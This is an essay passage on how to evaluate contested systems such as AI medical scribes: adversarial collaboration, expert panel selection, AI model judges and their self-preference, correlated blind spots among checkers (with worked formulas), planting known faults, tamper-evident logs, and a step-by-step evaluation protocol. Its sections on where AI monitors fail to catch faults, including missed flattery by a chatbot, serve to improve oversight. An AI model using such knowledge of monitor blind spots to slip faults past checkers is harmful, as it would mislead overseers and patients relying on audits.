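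In an adversarial collaboration, a method promoted by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, people who disagree design a study together, write down in advance what each expects, and often appoint a neutral arbiter. Blue Cross and the American Hospital Association could do this for their dispute about scribes and billing. They might agree on a list of hospitals, the date each adopted a scribe, and a comparison group of hospitals without scribes. Each side would try to close the other's loopholes before anyone knew which side those loopholes would favour. The process is slow, and Kahneman found that people rarely changed their minds afterwards, but uncommitted readers can still learn from the result.

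Agreement between opposed groups is good evidence when one group would have preferred a different answer. In *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models Through User Evaluations* (2025), Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall had about 10,000 Americans judge the political slant of answers from 24 AI models. Republicans saw a stronger slant to the left than Democrats did, but Democrats also thought that most of the models leaned left, which Republicans' wish to find bias can't explain.

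Democrats also saw the answers as left-leaning, so the perception isn't merely partisan. But the answers could still be accurate. Both groups might call a true statement left-leaning if they mostly hear it from left-wing politicians, and a panel that includes both groups can't correct an error they share.

Whoever chooses the panel can also choose badly. Forum AI's *How We Pick the Right Experts to Evaluate AI* describes the evaluation company's own method, which puts less weight on having equal numbers from each side than on finding experts who understand the other side. The company uses only named experts, reasoning that people with a public reputation are harder to pressure. That is plausible for pressure from a client, but an expert whose reputation depends on one political camp may find it harder to disagree with that camp under her own name than anonymously.

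### When the checker is another AI model

Repeating an evaluation with people is expensive, so developers and evaluators increasingly use a model judge, an AI model that grades the outputs of AI systems. A model judge has no salary or career to protect, but it may still favour one side. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) cites research in which GPT-4 preferred text that it would have been likely to write. A model judge comparing AI scribes for a hospital might therefore give a better mark to the one built on a model similar to itself.

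A model judge can also miss what the system it is grading missed. Suppose two checkers each overlook 20% of faults. If *p* is the share that each one misses and ρ is the correlation between their misses, then:

P(both miss) = *p*² + ρ*p*(1 − *p*)

If two checkers each miss 20% of faults and their errors are independent, the correlation between their errors (ρ) is 0 and both miss 0.2², or 4% of faults. If ρ is 0.5, the correlation adds 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.8, or 8 percentage points, so both miss 12%, three times as many, although each checker is as good as before. If ρ is 1, the second checker misses the same faults as the first, so 20% still escape.

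Adding more checkers of the same kind hardly helps. Ghanem and Al-Bander use a model from reliability engineering in which checkers that share a component all miss certain faults. A correlation of 0.5 could arise if checkers built on the same AI model all missed the same 11% or so of faults, and each independently missed 10% of the rest, for a total of about 20% each. Two such checkers would let 12% of faults escape. A third would reduce this to 11.2%, and even a thousand wouldn't reduce it below 11%. If the third checker were instead of a different kind, with the same 20% miss rate but errors unrelated to those of the first two, 2.4% of faults would escape.

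Using models from different companies helps less than one might expect. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a panel of nine model judges from seven families whose verdicts were equivalent to roughly two independent votes. By their formula, *n* checkers with correlation ρ count as *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) independent ones, so the panel's correlation was about 0.44. Human reviewers don't share a model's components, but they may find the same cases hard, so their errors may not be wholly independent either.

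An evaluator can measure the problem by planting known faults. If it hides 100 errors in a set of notes and two checkers miss the same 12, it shouldn't rely on the 4% figure. This method only covers the kinds of error that someone thought to plant. Anthropic used its own models to classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude, and those counts could leave out a kind of flattery that Claude doesn't detect. Having people reread a random sample, including conversations that the models had classified as harmless, would give some idea of how much is missing.

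Ghanem and Al-Bander would grade an audit by the weakest of three things: who controls the auditor, how many components the auditor shares with the system, and whether anyone could have altered the evidence. A company can make any later change to a log detectable by depositing a digital fingerprint of it with an outside body when it writes the log. But the fingerprint will still match a log that was incomplete from the start, so auditors also need to know what the record covers.

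### A protocol for an AI scribe

Suppose Hawaii Pacific Health were to repeat its pilot with the same 79 clinicians and wanted an answer that a sceptic would accept. No single judge could answer everything, so the protocol gives each party the question it can answer best:

| Who answers | Question | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | Is writing notes less tiring? | Anonymous survey run by the evaluator |
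| Patients | Did the clinician listen, and did you know about the recording? | Survey that mentions the scribe only at the end |
| Medical coders | How much extra work do the notes cause? | Log of queries sent back to doctors |
| Medical group | Did working time and billing change? | Time logs and bills for everyone in the pilot |
| Abridge | Which version was running, and when did it change? | Dated record of versions and settings |
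| Insurers | Which diagnoses deserve a closer look? | Claims, before they learn which clinicians had the scribe |
| Outside evaluator | How many errors are in the notes? | Recordings of visits |

The work would go as follows:

1. The medical group pays the full fee into an account that it doesn't control. Someone outside the group draws the evaluator by lot from a list of qualified ones with no business ties to Abridge or the group.
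2. The evaluator writes the plan, and every party in the table comments on it. The plan defines a serious error, says what after-hours work means in both the survey and the logs, and states which results would end the contract. The evaluator publishes it before the pilot starts.
3. A lottery gives 40 clinicians the scribe now and the other 39 three months later. The analysis includes everyone by group, even those who hardly use it.
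4. The evaluator records a random sample of visits in both groups, with patients' consent. Abridge keeps its own recordings for only 30 days, so the evaluator has to store copies.
5. Two physicians from outside the group compare each note with its recording. The evaluator puts all notes into the same layout, plants some known errors, and asks the physicians afterwards to guess which notes came from the scribe.
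6. One coder chosen by an insurer and one chosen by the medical group code the same visits from the recordings, without seeing the bill. A third coder settles their disagreements, and the evaluator compares the results with what the group charged.
7. A second team re-scores a fifth of the notes. Abridge and the medical group get two weeks to correct facts and identify trade secrets, and the published report states what the evaluator removed and whether it matters.

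The physicians in step 5 should score both the scribe's draft and the note the clinician signed, which would show how many errors clinicians catch. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) argues that finding faults in a whole system requires testing the whole system, which here includes the clinician who checks the draft.

The note review would probably be the most expensive step. If two physicians each spent 15 minutes on every note, reviewing 400 notes from each group would take 400 hours of physician time. If about 5% of notes contained a serious error, the estimated difference between the groups would be accurate to within about three percentage points at best, and halving that margin would take four times as many notes. A small clinic couldn't afford this, but several clinics using the same scribe could share one review and do only the surveys and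 time logs themselves.

Patients who refuse recording may differ from those who agree, for example because they have something sensitive to discuss, and the review would not cover their notes. The clinicians would also know that someone was checking, so they might read their drafts more carefully than usual. A year later, once the novelty had worn off, reviewers could repeat the signed-note check on a few weeks chosen without warning to see whether the clinicians were still reading as carefully.
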